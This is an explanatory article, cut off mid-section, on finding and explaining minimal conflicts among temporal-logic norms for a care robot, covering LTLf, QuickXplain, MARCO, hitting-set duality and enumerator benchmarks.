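# Explaining why a robot cannot obey all its rules: minimal conflicts among norms

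## What it means that no plan obeys every norm

Robots that work near people are given rules of conduct along with their tasks, such as arriving on time, keeping out of private rooms and making no noise at night. In automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions before the robot moves, a designer can write these rules as logical formulas and have the program search for a plan that meets them all. Sometimes no such plan exists. The program then reports only that it failed, so a nurse or an engineer doesn't learn whether the reason lies in the rules, in the building or in what other people might do. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, hold that conflicts between norms are ordinary in human life. They also point out that a planner that maximises the chance of obeying all norms together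 is no use when that chance is zero, because every course of action, sensible or awful, then scores the same.

A small example is enough to show most of what can go wrong. A care robot stands at its dock D with medicine for a patient in room R. It can go through another resident's bedroom (two moves: into the bedroom, then into R), along a corridor (again two moves) or the long way round the building (four moves). The routes meet only at D and R. The bedroom is occupied, the corridor floor is wet, and nothing the robot can do changes either fact. Time runs in steps from step 0, and in each step the robot makes one move or waits. Reaching R counts as delivering. The robot has five norms:

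- n1: deliver the medicine by step 3.
- n2: never enter an occupied bedroom.
- n3: never cross a wet floor.
- n4: never play sound.
- n5: be at the dock at step 3 (say, because a nurse collects the robot there).

A norm here is a rule for the robot's behaviour (a duty, a prohibition or a deadline), written as a formula that a plan either meets or breaks. A plan is compliant if the robot can carry it out in the given situation and it meets every norm.

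### Writing the norms as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for sequences of states. Computer scientists first used it to specify programs that may run forever. A delivery ends, so LTLf, the version for finite sequences, suits it better. De Giacomo and Vardi gave what is now the usual account of LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Formulas start from facts that are true or false at each step, such as atD, atR, inBedroom or wet. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) connect these facts, and a few operators refer to time. Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote the norms of a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in the same style.

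The operator G means "always", so G φ is true at a step if φ is true from that step through the last one. Three of the norms need no other temporal operator.

- n2 = G ¬(inBedroom ∧ occupied)
- n3 = G ¬(inCorridor ∧ wet)
- n4 = G ¬sound

The formula for n2 is a little stricter than the English sentence. It forbids the robot from being in an occupied bedroom, so the robot would violate n2 if a resident walked in.

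The formula X φ ("next φ") is true at a step if there is a next step and φ is true there. So X X X φ is true at step 0 if there is a step 3 and φ is true there.

- n5 = X X X atD
- n1 = atR ∨ X atR ∨ X X atR ∨ X X X atR

The clash between n1 and n5 depends on X requiring a next step to exist. LTLf also has a "weak next" operator, N. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) defines N like X except at the last state, where N φ is true and X φ is false. If the designer had written n5 with N instead of X, a robot that reached R at step 2 and ended its plan there would have complied with n5, because its plan would have had no step 3.

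The last two operators are F and U. F means "eventually", so F φ is true if φ is true now or at some later step. F atR is the delivery norm without its deadline, and the robot could meet it together with n2, n3 and n4 by taking the longer route. U means "until", so φ U ψ is true if ψ is true now or at some later step and φ is true at every step before that. A milder form of n4 would be ¬sound U atR, which requires the robot to stay silent until it reaches R and also requires it to get there.

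Familiar formulas can change meaning on finite runs. On an endless run, G F atD requires the robot to keep returning to the dock, but on a finite run it requires only that the robot be at the dock at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out for formulas of this shape.

### Why every route fails

Any plan that meets n1 reaches R by step 3. The long way takes four moves, so the robot must go through the bedroom, which breaks n2, or the corridor, which breaks n3. No plan can therefore obey n1, n2 and n3 together. The norm n5 creates a separate problem because the robot can reach R at step 2 at the earliest and needs two more moves to return to D, so it cannot be back before step 4.

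| Plan | Position at steps 0 to 4 | Norms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Through the bedroom, then stay in R | D, bedroom, R, R, R | n2, n5 |
| Through the corridor, then stay in R | D, corridor, R, R, R | n3, n5 |
| Long way round at once | D, on the way, on the way, on the way, R | n1, n5 |
| Wait at D until step 3, then long way round | D, D, D, D, on the way | n1 |

The last plan breaks only one norm but delivers the medicine at step 7. The patient would presumably prefer the plan above it, which breaks two norms but delivers at step 4. A plan either meets a formula or breaks it, so a delivery one step late breaks n1 just as a delivery four steps late does. Counting broken norms therefore doesn't measure how late the medicine arrives.

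The five norms do not contradict one another, however. All five formulas are true of a sequence of states in which the robot is at D at step 0, in R at steps 1 and 2, and back at D at step 3, silent throughout. This sequence is impossible in the actual building, where R is two moves from D, but the norms do not specify distances. The norms conflict only when combined with the map and the facts of the day (the bedroom is occupied and the floor is wet).

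De Giacomo and Vardi show how to express a map in the same logic. They start from STRIPS-style planning, where each action has a precondition and a list of facts that it makes true or false. For every action, they write three formulas. The first requires the precondition to hold just before the action, the second requires the effects to hold just after, and the third keeps every other fact unchanged. For the move from D into the corridor, the first two are G(X enterCorridorFromD → atD) and G(X enterCorridorFromD → X(inCorridor ∧ ¬atD)). The third kind keeps the floor wet, since none of the robot's actions dries it. Further formulas describe the start state and allow exactly one action at a time. A plan exists exactly when some sequence of states satisfies all of these formulas and the goal.

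For the care robot, the fixed background, B, consists of the map, the actions and the facts. Some sequence satisfies the five norms on their own, but no sequence satisfies them together with B. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, a 2024 paper on explanation, calls formulas like those in B "hard", meaning that every solution must satisfy them. Someone deciding what to give up therefore considers only the other formulas, which here are the norms.

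### Unsatisfiable, unsolvable, unrealizable

Three similar words mark three different ways for a set of norms to fail.

A set of formulas is unsatisfiable if no sequence of states satisfies all of them. Suppose somebody adds the norm F sound, which requires playing a chime at some point, and keeps n4. Rebuilding the home or mopping the floor would not let a robot obey both norms, so one of them has to be changed or removed.

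A set of norms is unsolvable if no plan that the robot can carry out in this situation meets it, though some imaginable sequence of states might. The norms n1, n2 and n3 are unsolvable while the corridor is wet, but the robot could meet all three if it were dry. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, uses Ruth Barcan Marcus's definition, under which rules are consistent if there is some possible world where agents can obey all of them in every circumstance of that world. (This is a stricter test than satisfiability, which requires only one sequence of states that meets the norms.) McConnell gives the example of a defence lawyer who has a duty to keep a client's confidences and a duty to tell the court of the client's perjury. The two duties would never conflict in a world without perjury, but that does not help a lawyer whose client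 has just lied under oath. Likewise, a consistent rulebook does not help the care robot deliver the medicine. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, similarly distinguish sets of rules that are inconsistent in all circumstances from those that are inconsistent only under particular conditions. The rules they study are written by lawyers, ethicists and others for machines such as assistive-care robots.

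Norms are unrealizable when the robot cannot guarantee that it will meet them whatever its surroundings do. In a variant of the example, the corridor is still wet and the bedroom is empty at the start, but its resident may go in at any step. If the resident stays out, the robot can go through the bedroom and meet n1, n2 and n3, but it cannot ensure that the resident stays out. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) defines a strategy as a function from the moves of the surroundings so far to the robot's next move, with the robot moving first. A strategy wins if the robot ends up meeting the formula whatever the surroundings do. No strategy wins here, because the resident may enter the bedroom at step 1 and stay there. A robot that also enters at step 1 breaks n2, and a robot that waits has only the wet corridor and the slow route left.

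Unsatisfiable norms are unsolvable in every building. If no plan works when the surroundings behave in one expected way, no strategy can work against all the ways they might behave. The chime, the wet floor and the wandering resident show that the converse of each implication is false. The questions also differ in how hard they are to decide. Satisfiability for LTLf and the existence of a STRIPS plan are both PSPACE-complete, so they can be decided with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though the time may grow exponentially. As Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) recall in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, realizability for LTLf is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

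### The two minimal conflicts

The five norms clash, but n4 has nothing to do with the conflict. A core is any subset of the norms that the robot cannot meet together, so it may include irrelevant norms such as n4. Of the 32 subsets of the five norms, ten are cores. Each contains n1, along with n5 or both n2 and n3.

A minimal conflict is a core from which nobody can remove a norm without ending the conflict. The example has two, {n1, n2, n3} and {n1, n5}. Removing one norm at a time confirms this:

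- From {n1, n2, n3}, take away n1, and the robot can wait at the dock. Take away n2, and it can go through the bedroom and deliver at step 2. Take away n3, and it can do the same through the corridor.
- From {n1, n5}, take away n1, and the robot can stay at the dock. Take away n5, and it can deliver by either short route.

The check of {n1, n5} can include short routes that break n2 or n3, because testing a subset means setting aside the norms outside it while keeping the map and the facts. There is no third minimal conflict. Every minimal conflict contains n1, because without n1 the robot can obey all the other norms by waiting silently at the dock. A minimal conflict that contains n1 but not n5 needs both n2 and n3 to rule out the two short routes.

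A conflict among three norms is easy to miss. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as two obligations that cannot both be met, and {n1, n5} fits that definition. In {n1, n2, n3}, the robot can obey any two of the norms but not all three. A program that compared norms only in pairs would find the conflict over the dock but miss the one over the routes. Feng and colleagues list the restriction to two rules at a time as one limitation of earlier tools for checking norms of this kind.

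A minimal conflict can have more members than the smallest one, which here is {n1, n5}. Roveri and colleagues distinguish the two as "minimal" and "minimum" cores. An engineer who saw only the smallest conflict might well drop n5, run the planner again and get the same failure, because {n1, n2, n3} would still conflict.

To make a repair, the engineer needs a minimal correction set, a set of norms whose removal makes the rest achievable together and none of which can be restored without bringing back a conflict. The three such sets are {n1}, {n2, n5} and {n3, n5}. For example, removing n2 and n5 lets the robot deliver through the bedroom, but restoring n5 would create a clash with n1, and restoring n2 would bring back the conflict over the routes. The table lists the same three sets as the norms broken by the waiting plan, the bedroom plan and the corridor plan, respectively. Setting off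 at once on the long way breaks n1 and n5, which is more than necessary, since the robot could have kept n5 by waiting. Every correction set includes at least one norm from each minimal conflict, and {n1} needs only one norm because n1 belongs to both conflicts.

The same pattern occurs outside robotics. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) works through a propositional formula of four clauses, with one conflict of two clauses and another of three. The conflicts share one clause, and the formula has five cores and three correction sets. The care robot has ten cores because each of the five can occur with or without n4.

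The name for a minimal conflict varies by field. Kabir and Meel call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses MUS for a minimal unsolvable subset of the goals in a planning task. In its example, a family has an afternoon with shopping, cooking dinner and a children's sports match. Cooking and the match both need the evening, so these two goals form the only minimal conflict, and giving up either one resolves it. Both papers abbreviate correction sets as MCS.

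Thirty-two selections are few enough to try by hand. Thirty norms would give more than a billion selections, so programs that look for conflicts need better methods than trying them all.

### Four answers to the nurse

If the nurse asks why no plan obeys every norm, four quite different answers can all be true, so choosing among them requires some criterion besides truth.

One reply is that the robot cannot obey n1, n2 and n3 together, or n1 and n5 together. This tells the nurse which norms conflict and that n4 is not among them. She does not learn that a wet floor contributes to the conflict unless somebody adds the facts.

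Another reply shows how the surroundings can prevent the robot from obeying its norms. This reply doesn't apply to the home as first described, where only the robot acts. Once the resident can come and go, the reply gives a course of events in which the robot heads for the bedroom, the resident steps in, and n2 is broken.

The nurse could instead be told what would have to change. Giving up n1 would resolve the conflicts, and so would giving up both n2 and n5, or both n3 and n5. Changing the facts can also help, but here it isn't enough by itself. Mopping the corridor dry would end the conflict over the routes, but n1 and n5 would still conflict, so somebody would also have to release the robot from its appointment at the dock.

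The robot could instead present its least bad plan and defend it, which requires a ranking of the norms. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) gives each norm a priority and a weight. Its robot never sacrifices a higher-priority norm for lower-priority ones, however many there are, and it trades off norms of equal priority according to their weights. When asked why it did something, the robot compares its action with the alternatives and shows that they would have served its norms no better. If all five of the care robot's norms had equal priority and weight, the robot would wait at the dock and break n1. If n1 had the highest priority, the robot would go through the bedroom or the corridor, miss its appointment at the dock, and have to explain to the nurse why disturbing a resident or crossing a wet floor was the lesser fault.

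## Naming the rules that clash: how a minimal conflict is found

If the nurse hears that the robot cannot obey n1, n2 and n3 together, she can ignore the sound rule and the dock appointment when thinking about the routes, because the clash exists without them. The best reason for giving a minimal conflict as the answer is that it shows that the norms outside it play no part in that clash. Those norms can still be part of other clashes. For example, n5 has nothing to do with the routes but conflicts with n1 over the dock.

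The saving is modest with five norms. In *Property Specification Patterns at Work*, Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues checked artificially generated sets of up to 1,920 requirements for machines such as robot arms. They argue that a proof of inconsistency alone can be useless to a designer, who still has to find the few requirements that cause it.

A minimal conflict is also easy to check. Confirming that {n1, n2, n3} is one takes four tests, one of all three norms together and one of each pair. The robot can obey any pair, and the nurse can check the plan for each. She cannot confirm from any single plan that all three norms are impossible to obey together, so in a large building she has to trust the planner's search on that point. In general, confirming a minimal conflict of k norms takes k + 1 tests, and the checker does not need to know how the program found it.

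### What the algorithms need

A program that looks for minimal conflicts needs a yes/no test of whether the robot can meet a given set of norms together. The map and the facts of the day stay fixed throughout. A planner, a solver for temporal formulas or any other reasoning program can run this test, and the algorithms below don't depend on how it does so.

They also depend on monotonicity. Maoz and Shalom, in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, call a property of sets monotonic if, whenever a set has it, every larger set containing that set has it too. Conflict among norms is monotonic because any plan that meets n1, n4 and n5 also meets n1 and n5. If no plan meets both n1 and n5, no plan meets all three, so adding a norm never ends a conflict unless the new norm cancels another one, as an exception does.

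Because of monotonicity, one test can settle many selections. If the answer for {n1, n5} is "no", it is also "no" for all eight selections that contain both norms. Similarly, a "yes" for {n2, n3, n4, n5} means "yes" for all sixteen of its subsets, including the empty set and the set itself.

### Removing one norm at a time

The deletion algorithm starts with the whole conflicting set, removes one norm at a time in some order, and runs the test after each removal. If the remaining norms still conflict, the removed norm stays out for good. If the robot can meet the remaining norms, the algorithm puts the removed norm back. The table shows two runs on the care robot, one from n1 to n5 and one from n5 to n1.

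| Test | Norms tested, order n1 to n5 | Outcome | Norms tested, order n5 to n1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n2, n3, n4, n5 | achievable, restore n1 | n1, n2, n3, n4 | conflict, drop n5 |
| 2 | n1, n3, n4, n5 | conflict, drop n2 | n1, n2, n3 | conflict, drop n4 |
| 3 | n1, n4, n5 | conflict, drop n3 | n1, n2 | achievable, restore n3 |
| 4 | n1, n5 | conflict, drop n4 | n1, n3 | achievable, restore n2 |
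| 5 | n1 | achievable, restore n5 | n2, n3 | achievable, restore n1 |
| Result | {n1, n5} | | {n1, n2, n3} | |

A single pass is enough, even though the set keeps shrinking after a norm has been tested and kept. In the run from n1 to n5, n1 stays because the robot can meet the other four norms. The run ends with {n1, n5}. Removing n1 from that set would leave only n5, which is one of those four norms, so the robot could meet it.

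Each run takes five tests, and in general n norms take n tests. The two runs return different conflicts, although nothing about the home has changed. The result depends on which of n2, n3 and n5 the algorithm tries first. If it tries n5 first, it drops n5, because the conflict over the routes remains, and must then keep n2 and n3. If it tries n2 or n3 first, it breaks up the conflict over the routes and must keep n5. Of the 120 possible orders, 40 put n5 ahead of n2 and n3. A program that shuffled the norms before each run would therefore report the conflict over the dock to the nurse two times out of three, and the one over the routes the rest of the time.

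Narizzano and colleagues point out that the deletion algorithm doesn't guarantee a smallest conflict. In their example, which has seven requirements and four minimal conflicts, the algorithm returns a conflict of three requirements when it goes through the list forwards and a conflict of two when it goes backwards. A designer can at least choose the order deliberately. The algorithm discards each norm it can as it goes through the list, so norms late in the order are more likely to appear in the conflict it returns.

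For long lists, running one test per norm can take too long, since each test may be a hard planning or satisfiability problem. Narizzano and colleagues also tried a version that splits the list in two and discards one half if the other conflicts by itself. The two versions took about equally long on randomly generated sets of 8 and 16 requirements, but the splitting version was at least ten times faster on sets of 32 and 60. With a limit of ten minutes, removing requirements one at a time produced an answer for 62 of 65 sets in one group and only 43 of 83 in another.

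### QuickXplain: halving the list

The best-known algorithm of the splitting kind is QuickXplain. Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, designed it for interactive programs whose users want an explanation to contain the constraints that matter most to them. The user, or the designer, ranks the norms from most to least important. The program then works with a background, which it assumes throughout a search, and a ranked list of candidates, from which it picks the norms needed to complete a conflict. At the start the background holds only the map and the facts. One round goes as follows:

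1. If the program has just added norms to the background, it tests whether the background now conflicts by itself. If so, the candidates have nothing to contribute, and the program returns none of them.
2. If only one candidate is left, the program returns it.
3. Otherwise it splits the list into a more important part and a less important part. It adds the more important part to the background and searches the less important part for norms that complete a conflict.
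4. It takes the more important part out of the background again, puts in the norms it has just found, and searches the more important part in the same way. The answer consists of the norms from both searches.

Suppose the norms are ranked n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, with delivery as the most important. The program splits off n4 and n5 and tests {n1, n2, n3}. It finds a conflict, so it discards n4 and n5 after a single test. It then splits the remaining norms into {n1, n2} and {n3}. The robot can meet n1 and n2 together by using the corridor, so n3 must be part of the conflict. Keeping n3, the program checks whether n1 and n2 are also part of it. The robot can meet n3 alone, n1 with n3, and n2 with n3, so both n1 and n2 have to stay. The program therefore returns {n1, n2, n3} as the minimal conflict after five tests.

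If the dock appointment ranks highest and delivery lowest, QuickXplain returns {n1, n5}. It again splits the list into three and two and takes six tests, one more than the deletion algorithm, because the list is too short for halving to reduce the number of tests.

The saving in tests comes when the conflict is small and the list of norms is long. Maoz and Shalom show that the worst-case number of tests is proportional to k + k log(n/k), where n is the number of norms and k is the size of the largest minimal conflict. For a thousand norms and conflicts of two, this expression is about 20 (using base-2 logarithms), while the deletion algorithm always takes a thousand tests. The bound omits a constant factor, but the difference is large enough to remain after including it. The advantage disappears if nearly every norm belongs to the conflict.

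QuickXplain returns the same conflict as the deletion algorithm would if it tried removing norms in order from least to most important. It leaves out a low-ranking norm whenever the higher-ranking ones already conflict. If the nurse ranks n5 last and hears {n1, n2, n3}, she knows that giving up the dock appointment would not be enough. Hearing {n1, n5} under the same ranking would mean the program has an error.

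Junker described the method as the basis for the explanation facility of a leading industrial constraint-programming tool. The recursion is hard to follow on a first reading. Rodler (2020) later worked through it on eight elements and formally proved it correct in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*.

An algorithm with a good bound on the number of tests is not always the fastest. Maoz and Shalom compared QuickXplain with delta debugging, which divides the list into parts, tests each part alone and the list without each part, and then repeats this with smaller parts. In the worst case, delta debugging needs a number of tests proportional to n². They ran both on 70 specifications that no controller could guarantee to meet, 40 of them written by students for Lego robots. Delta debugging was faster in every group they report. On the quickest cases, it took about a tenth of QuickXplain's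 time. On cases where delta debugging took over 100 seconds, it needed 0.84 of QuickXplain's time for the student specifications and 0.99 for the artificial ones, so the choice mattered much less for hard problems.

### Finding all the conflicts with MARCO

Of the 40 student specifications, 28 had more than one minimal conflict, and four had at least a hundred. An engineer who resolves the conflicts one by one may give up a rule they could have kept with a better choice.

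MARCO finds all the minimal conflicts if it has enough time. Liffiton and Malik (2013) published it in *Enumerating Infeasibility*, and Previti and Marques-Silva published a nearly identical algorithm the same year. The four researchers then described it together in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015), where they explain that the name comes from "Mapping Regions of Constraints". The map is a propositional formula that records which selections of norms the program has already settled. It has one variable for each norm, x1 to x5 in the example, and x1 is true if the selection contains n1. Every assignment that satisfies the formula stands for a selection whose status is still open.

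The program repeats four operations. It uses a propositional solver to find a selection of norms not yet settled, called the seed, and tests whether the robot can meet it. If the robot can, the program adds norms to the seed for as long as the robot can still meet them all. If the seed conflicts, the program shrinks it to a minimal conflict with the deletion algorithm, QuickXplain or any other method for finding one. It then adds a clause to the map to exclude every selection that this result settles. When no assignment satisfies the map, the program has settled every selection.

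In one possible run for the care robot, the program tries additions in the order n1 to n5 and removals in the same order.

| Seed | Test | Result of growing or shrinking | Clause added to the map | Selections newly settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {n3, n4} | achievable | grows to {n1, n3, n4} | x2 ∨ x5 | 8 |
| {n1, n2, n3, n4, n5} | conflict | shrinks to {n1, n5} | ¬x1 ∨ ¬x5 | 8 |
| {n1, n2, n3, n4} | conflict | shrinks to {n1, n2, n3} | ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 | 2 |
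| {n2} | achievable | grows to {n1, n2, n4} | x3 ∨ x5 | 4 |
| {n5} | achievable | grows to {n2, n3, n4, n5} | x1 | 10 |

The clause x2 ∨ x5 requires every later seed to contain n2 or n5. This rules out all subsets of {n1, n3, n4}, which the robot can meet. The clause ¬x1 ∨ ¬x5 rules out every selection that contains both n1 and n5, because those two norms conflict. After five seeds the program has settled all 32 selections, and the five clauses cannot all be satisfied. The last clause makes x1 true, so x5 must be false. Then x2 and x3 must both be true, which the third clause forbids.

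The run also produces repairs. Each grown set is as large as it can be, so the norms outside it form a minimal correction set. The three grown sets leave out {n2, n5}, {n3, n5} and {n1}. An engineer can stop the run at any point and keep the conflicts and repairs found so far, which matters if a complete list would take weeks.

CPMpy, a Python library for constraint programming, includes a function that finds minimal conflicts. It takes "hard" constraints, which it always keeps, and "soft" constraints, which it searches for conflicts. The map of the building and the facts of the day would be hard constraints, and the norms would be soft ones.

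Maoz and Shalom devised a different enumerator, Punch, for controllers that must cope with whatever their surroundings do, but it works for any monotonic property. Punch finds one minimal conflict, then tests the full set without each of that conflict's members in turn. If Punch finds {n1, n5} first, it tests the set without n1 and then without n5. Without n1, the robot can meet all the other norms, so n1 belongs to every minimal conflict. Without n5, the remaining four norms still conflict, so Punch searches them for further conflicts and finds {n1, n2, n3}. Before that second search, the engineer already knows that a second conflict exists and that n1 is the only norm whose removal alone resolves every conflict.

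### Every repair hits every conflict

MARCO finds conflicts and repairs in the same run because each collection determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each set, and it is minimal if removing any element would break that property. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and the minimal conflicts are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets. Liffiton and colleagues credit this observation to Raymond Reiter and to Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams. They were working on diagnosis, where a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working and a correction set is a set of components whose failure would explain what went wrong.

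The proof needs only monotonicity. Let H be the set of norms removed. If H contains no norm from some minimal conflict, that conflict remains intact, so the robot cannot obey the remaining norms. Conversely, if the robot cannot obey the remaining norms, the deletion algorithm would find a minimal conflict among them, and H contains no norm from that conflict. The robot can therefore obey the remaining norms exactly when H is a hitting set, meaning that it contains at least one norm from every minimal conflict. A hitting set is minimal when none of its norms can be restored without creating a conflict again.

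The other half follows by the same kind of argument. Let K be any selection of norms. If K shares no norm with some minimal correction set, then K lies within the norms that remain after that set is removed, and the robot can meet all of those. Conversely, if the robot can meet K, then K can be grown, as MARCO does, into a largest achievable set. The norms outside that set form a minimal correction set that shares no norm with K. So the norms in K conflict exactly when K contains at least one norm from every minimal correction set.

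In the example, the minimal conflicts are {n1, n5} and {n1, n2, n3}. The norm n1 hits both, which gives the correction set {n1}. Without n1, n5 must hit the first conflict and either n2 or n3 must hit the second, which gives {n2, n5} and {n3, n5}. The same method recovers the conflicts from these three correction sets. Any set that hits all three must contain n1, and it can hit the other two with either n5 alone or n2 and n3 together. None of these steps uses the planner, so an engineer who has the complete list of conflicts can work out the repairs just by combining the names of the norms.

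The task is still demanding, because a short list of one kind can produce a long list of the other. Ten non-overlapping conflicts of two norms each produce a total of 1,024 minimal correction sets, since a repair can remove either norm from each pair. Errors are also easy to make. Rodler mentions that Reiter's original algorithm contained a mistake, which Greiner later corrected.

### How many conflicts there can be

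Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas*, give an upper limit of 2ⁿ minimal conflicts among n formulas, or 1,024 for ten rules. Because no minimal conflict contains another, there can be at most 252 for ten rules.

This follows from counting the 10! orders in which the ten rules can be listed. A minimal conflict with s rules fills the first s places in s!(10 − s)! of these orders. No order can begin with two different minimal conflicts, because one would then contain the other. Each conflict comes first in at least 5! × 5! orders, the number when s is 5, so there are at most 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 minimal conflicts. For n rules, the limit is the number of ways to choose n/2 of them (rounded down if n is odd). It is 10 for the care robot's five norms, which have two conflicts, and 155,117,520 for thirty norms.

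An ordinary rulebook could reach the limit of 252. Suppose ten norms each require the robot to visit a different patient before noon, every visit takes equally long, and the robot has time for only four. Any five of these norms then form a minimal conflict, and there are 252 ways to choose five. A nurse would learn more from "there is time for only four visits" than from the full list of conflicts, and seeing just one conflict might mislead her into thinking that those five patients were the problem.

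Finding a smallest conflict can take far more tests than finding a minimal one. If a robot has ten norms and can meet any four of them together but no six, the smallest conflict has five or six members. Only tests of sets of five can settle which, because smaller sets always pass and larger ones always fail. If the robot can meet every set of five, a program that has only the yes/no test must try all 252 of them to be sure that the smallest conflict has six members. The deletion algorithm would return a minimal conflict after ten tests. With thirty norms and sets of fifteen, the corresponding numbers are 155,117,520 and thirty.

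The duality often gives a quicker way to find a smallest conflict. Every conflict must hit every correction set, so no conflict can be smaller than the smallest hitting set of the correction sets found so far. Suppose the program has found {n1} and {n2, n5}. One smallest hitting set is {n1, n2}. The robot can meet both of those norms, and adding other norms until no more fit leaves out {n3, n5}, which is a new correction set. Now the only hitting set with two members is {n1, n5}. The robot can't meet both of these norms, so they form a smallest conflict and the program can stop.

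Finding the smallest conflict may not be worth the effort, because the search can take exponentially long. Maoz and Shalom report that, on 26 of the student specifications, the conflicts QuickXplain returned had 4.5 members on average, while the smallest had 3.92, a difference of only about half a rule.

### Which enumerator is fastest

For robots that follow temporal rules, an enumerator's speed on temporal formulas matters most, but until 2018 most comparisons had used only propositional formulas. Bendík and Černá (2018), in *Evaluation of Domain Agnostic Approaches for Enumeration of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, ran four enumerators on three kinds of problem: SAT problems, which consist of propositional clauses; SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) problems, which add such things as arithmetic; and LTL (linear temporal logic) problems, which were sets of temporal formulas over infinite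 sequences.

All four algorithms keep a record of open selections or of known correction sets, but they differ in how they choose what to test next. MARCO chooses seeds that are as large as possible. TOME builds a chain of open selections from a small one to a large one and uses binary search to find where conflict first appears, which leaves less to shrink. ReMUS chooses its next seed between a conflict it has just found and the larger set that conflict came from, and repeats this on smaller and smaller sets. DAA uses the duality by computing a minimal hitting set of the correction sets found so far and testing it. If the hitting set conflicts, it is a minimal conflict. Otherwise, DAA grows it to obtain another correction set.

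Each of the four algorithms had an hour per problem. Bendík and Černá counted the minimal conflicts each one found, excluding the problems on which all four finished. The table gives the number of problems on which each algorithm found more minimal conflicts than any of the other three.

| | SAT | SMT | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems compared | 268 of 291 | 195 of 433 | 100 of 100 |
| ReMUS found the most | 140 | 94 | 0 |
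| MARCO found the most | 67 | 11 | 0 |
| TOME found the most | 13 | 3 | 100 |
| DAA found the most | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| No single winner | 36 | 69 | 0 |

ReMUS led on the SAT and SMT problems. TOME rarely ranked first on those, but it ranked first on every LTL problem. MARCO found about twice as many conflicts as ReMUS on the LTL problems. DAA came last on LTL, though it found at least one conflict in every problem, whereas on SAT and SMT it often found none.

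Bendík and Černá attribute the reversal to the computation needed to shrink a seed. For propositional clauses, special techniques shrink even a very large seed quickly, so its size matters little. Such techniques were much less developed for temporal formulas, where each test took a lot of computation and a small seed avoided many tests. ReMUS also looks for small seeds, but its method helps when the problem is large and has many similar conflicts. The SAT problems had up to 16 million constraints, while the LTL problems had 145 to 238 formulas and far fewer conflicts.

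The LTL result is the most relevant to the care robot, but it rests on the weakest test data. Bendík and Černá knew of no public collection of industrial LTL problems, so they generated formulas at random. Rules that people write for a robot tend to share a few topics and a common style, so they may well have the many similar conflicts that suit ReMUS. Bendík and Černá had also helped to invent both TOME and ReMUS, but they used the same external solvers for all four algorithms within each kind of problem and published their complete results, so others can repeat the test. The comparison does show that a ranking on propositional formulas is a poor guide to the ranking on temporal ones.

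### Newer work

Researchers still build on these algorithms. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, adapt QuickXplain to explain the decisions of neural networks, for example in recognising traffic signs, and use it to trade the size of an explanation against the time needed to compute it. Kabir and Meel, whose four-clause example resembles the care robot's conflicts, enumerate conflicts among propositional clauses using answer set programming. In this method, a person states a problem as logical rules, and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them in a particular technical sense.

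Ielo and colleagues wrote what is, to their knowledge, the first program that lists all minimal conflicts among LTLf formulas. It translates the formulas into an answer set program whose minimal conflicts correspond to those of the formulas, then uses an existing enumerator to list them. In their experiments, it was competitive even with tools that return only one conflict.

The translation has to limit the length of the sequences it considers, and a limit that is too low produces false conflicts. For example, the norm n5 requires the robot to be at the dock at step 3, and a sequence needs at least four states to have a step 3. With a limit of three states, no sequence meets n5, so the enumerator reports n5 alone as a conflict. Ielo and colleagues therefore check every candidate with an ordinary LTLf solver, which has no such limit. If the solver finds a sequence that meets the candidate,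 the program raises the limit and searches again. In theory, the necessary length can grow exponentially with the size of the formulas, but Ielo and colleagues found that much shorter sequences can be enough in practice.

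## Conflicts inside temporal rules: whole rules or parts of rules

A minimal conflict contains no norm that it could do without, but a norm in it can still contain a good deal that has nothing to do with the clash. Suppose the home gives the care robot two more rules:

- r1 = G(inBedroom → (lightsDim ∧ ¬talking ∧ announced))
- r2 = F(inBedroom ∧ talking)

Rule r1 requires dim lights, no talking and a prior announcement whenever the robot is in a bedroom. Rule r2 requires the robot to talk in a bedroom at some point, say to read out the instructions for a new medicine. No sequence of states satisfies both rules, whatever the building is like. The robot can obey either rule alone, so {r1, r2} is a minimal conflict. A nurse told only that the two rules conflict might drop r1, and the robot could then enter bedrooms unannounced. But r2 conflicts only with r1's ban on talking, so she could remove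 that ban and keep the rest of r1.

A careful designer could have avoided the problem by splitting r1 into three rules, one each for the lights, the talking and the announcement. Together they mean the same as r1, and the algorithms of the previous section would pick out the one about talking. But splitting a rule can change its meaning. A robot that talks only in the corridor and visits a bedroom in silence satisfies F inBedroom and F talking, but not F(inBedroom ∧ talking). Some specifications are also written as one large formula. Roveri and colleagues tested their tools on a family of 20 problems, each with exactly one top-level rule, so the only core made of whole rules is the entire problem.

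### Replacing parts by true or false

*Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (Schuppan, 2015) identifies which parts of the rules are needed for a conflict. The idea is to replace one part of a formula with true or false and see whether the conflict remains. If it does, the conflict didn't need that part. Each occurrence counts separately, so "talking" in r1 and "talking" in r2 are different parts.

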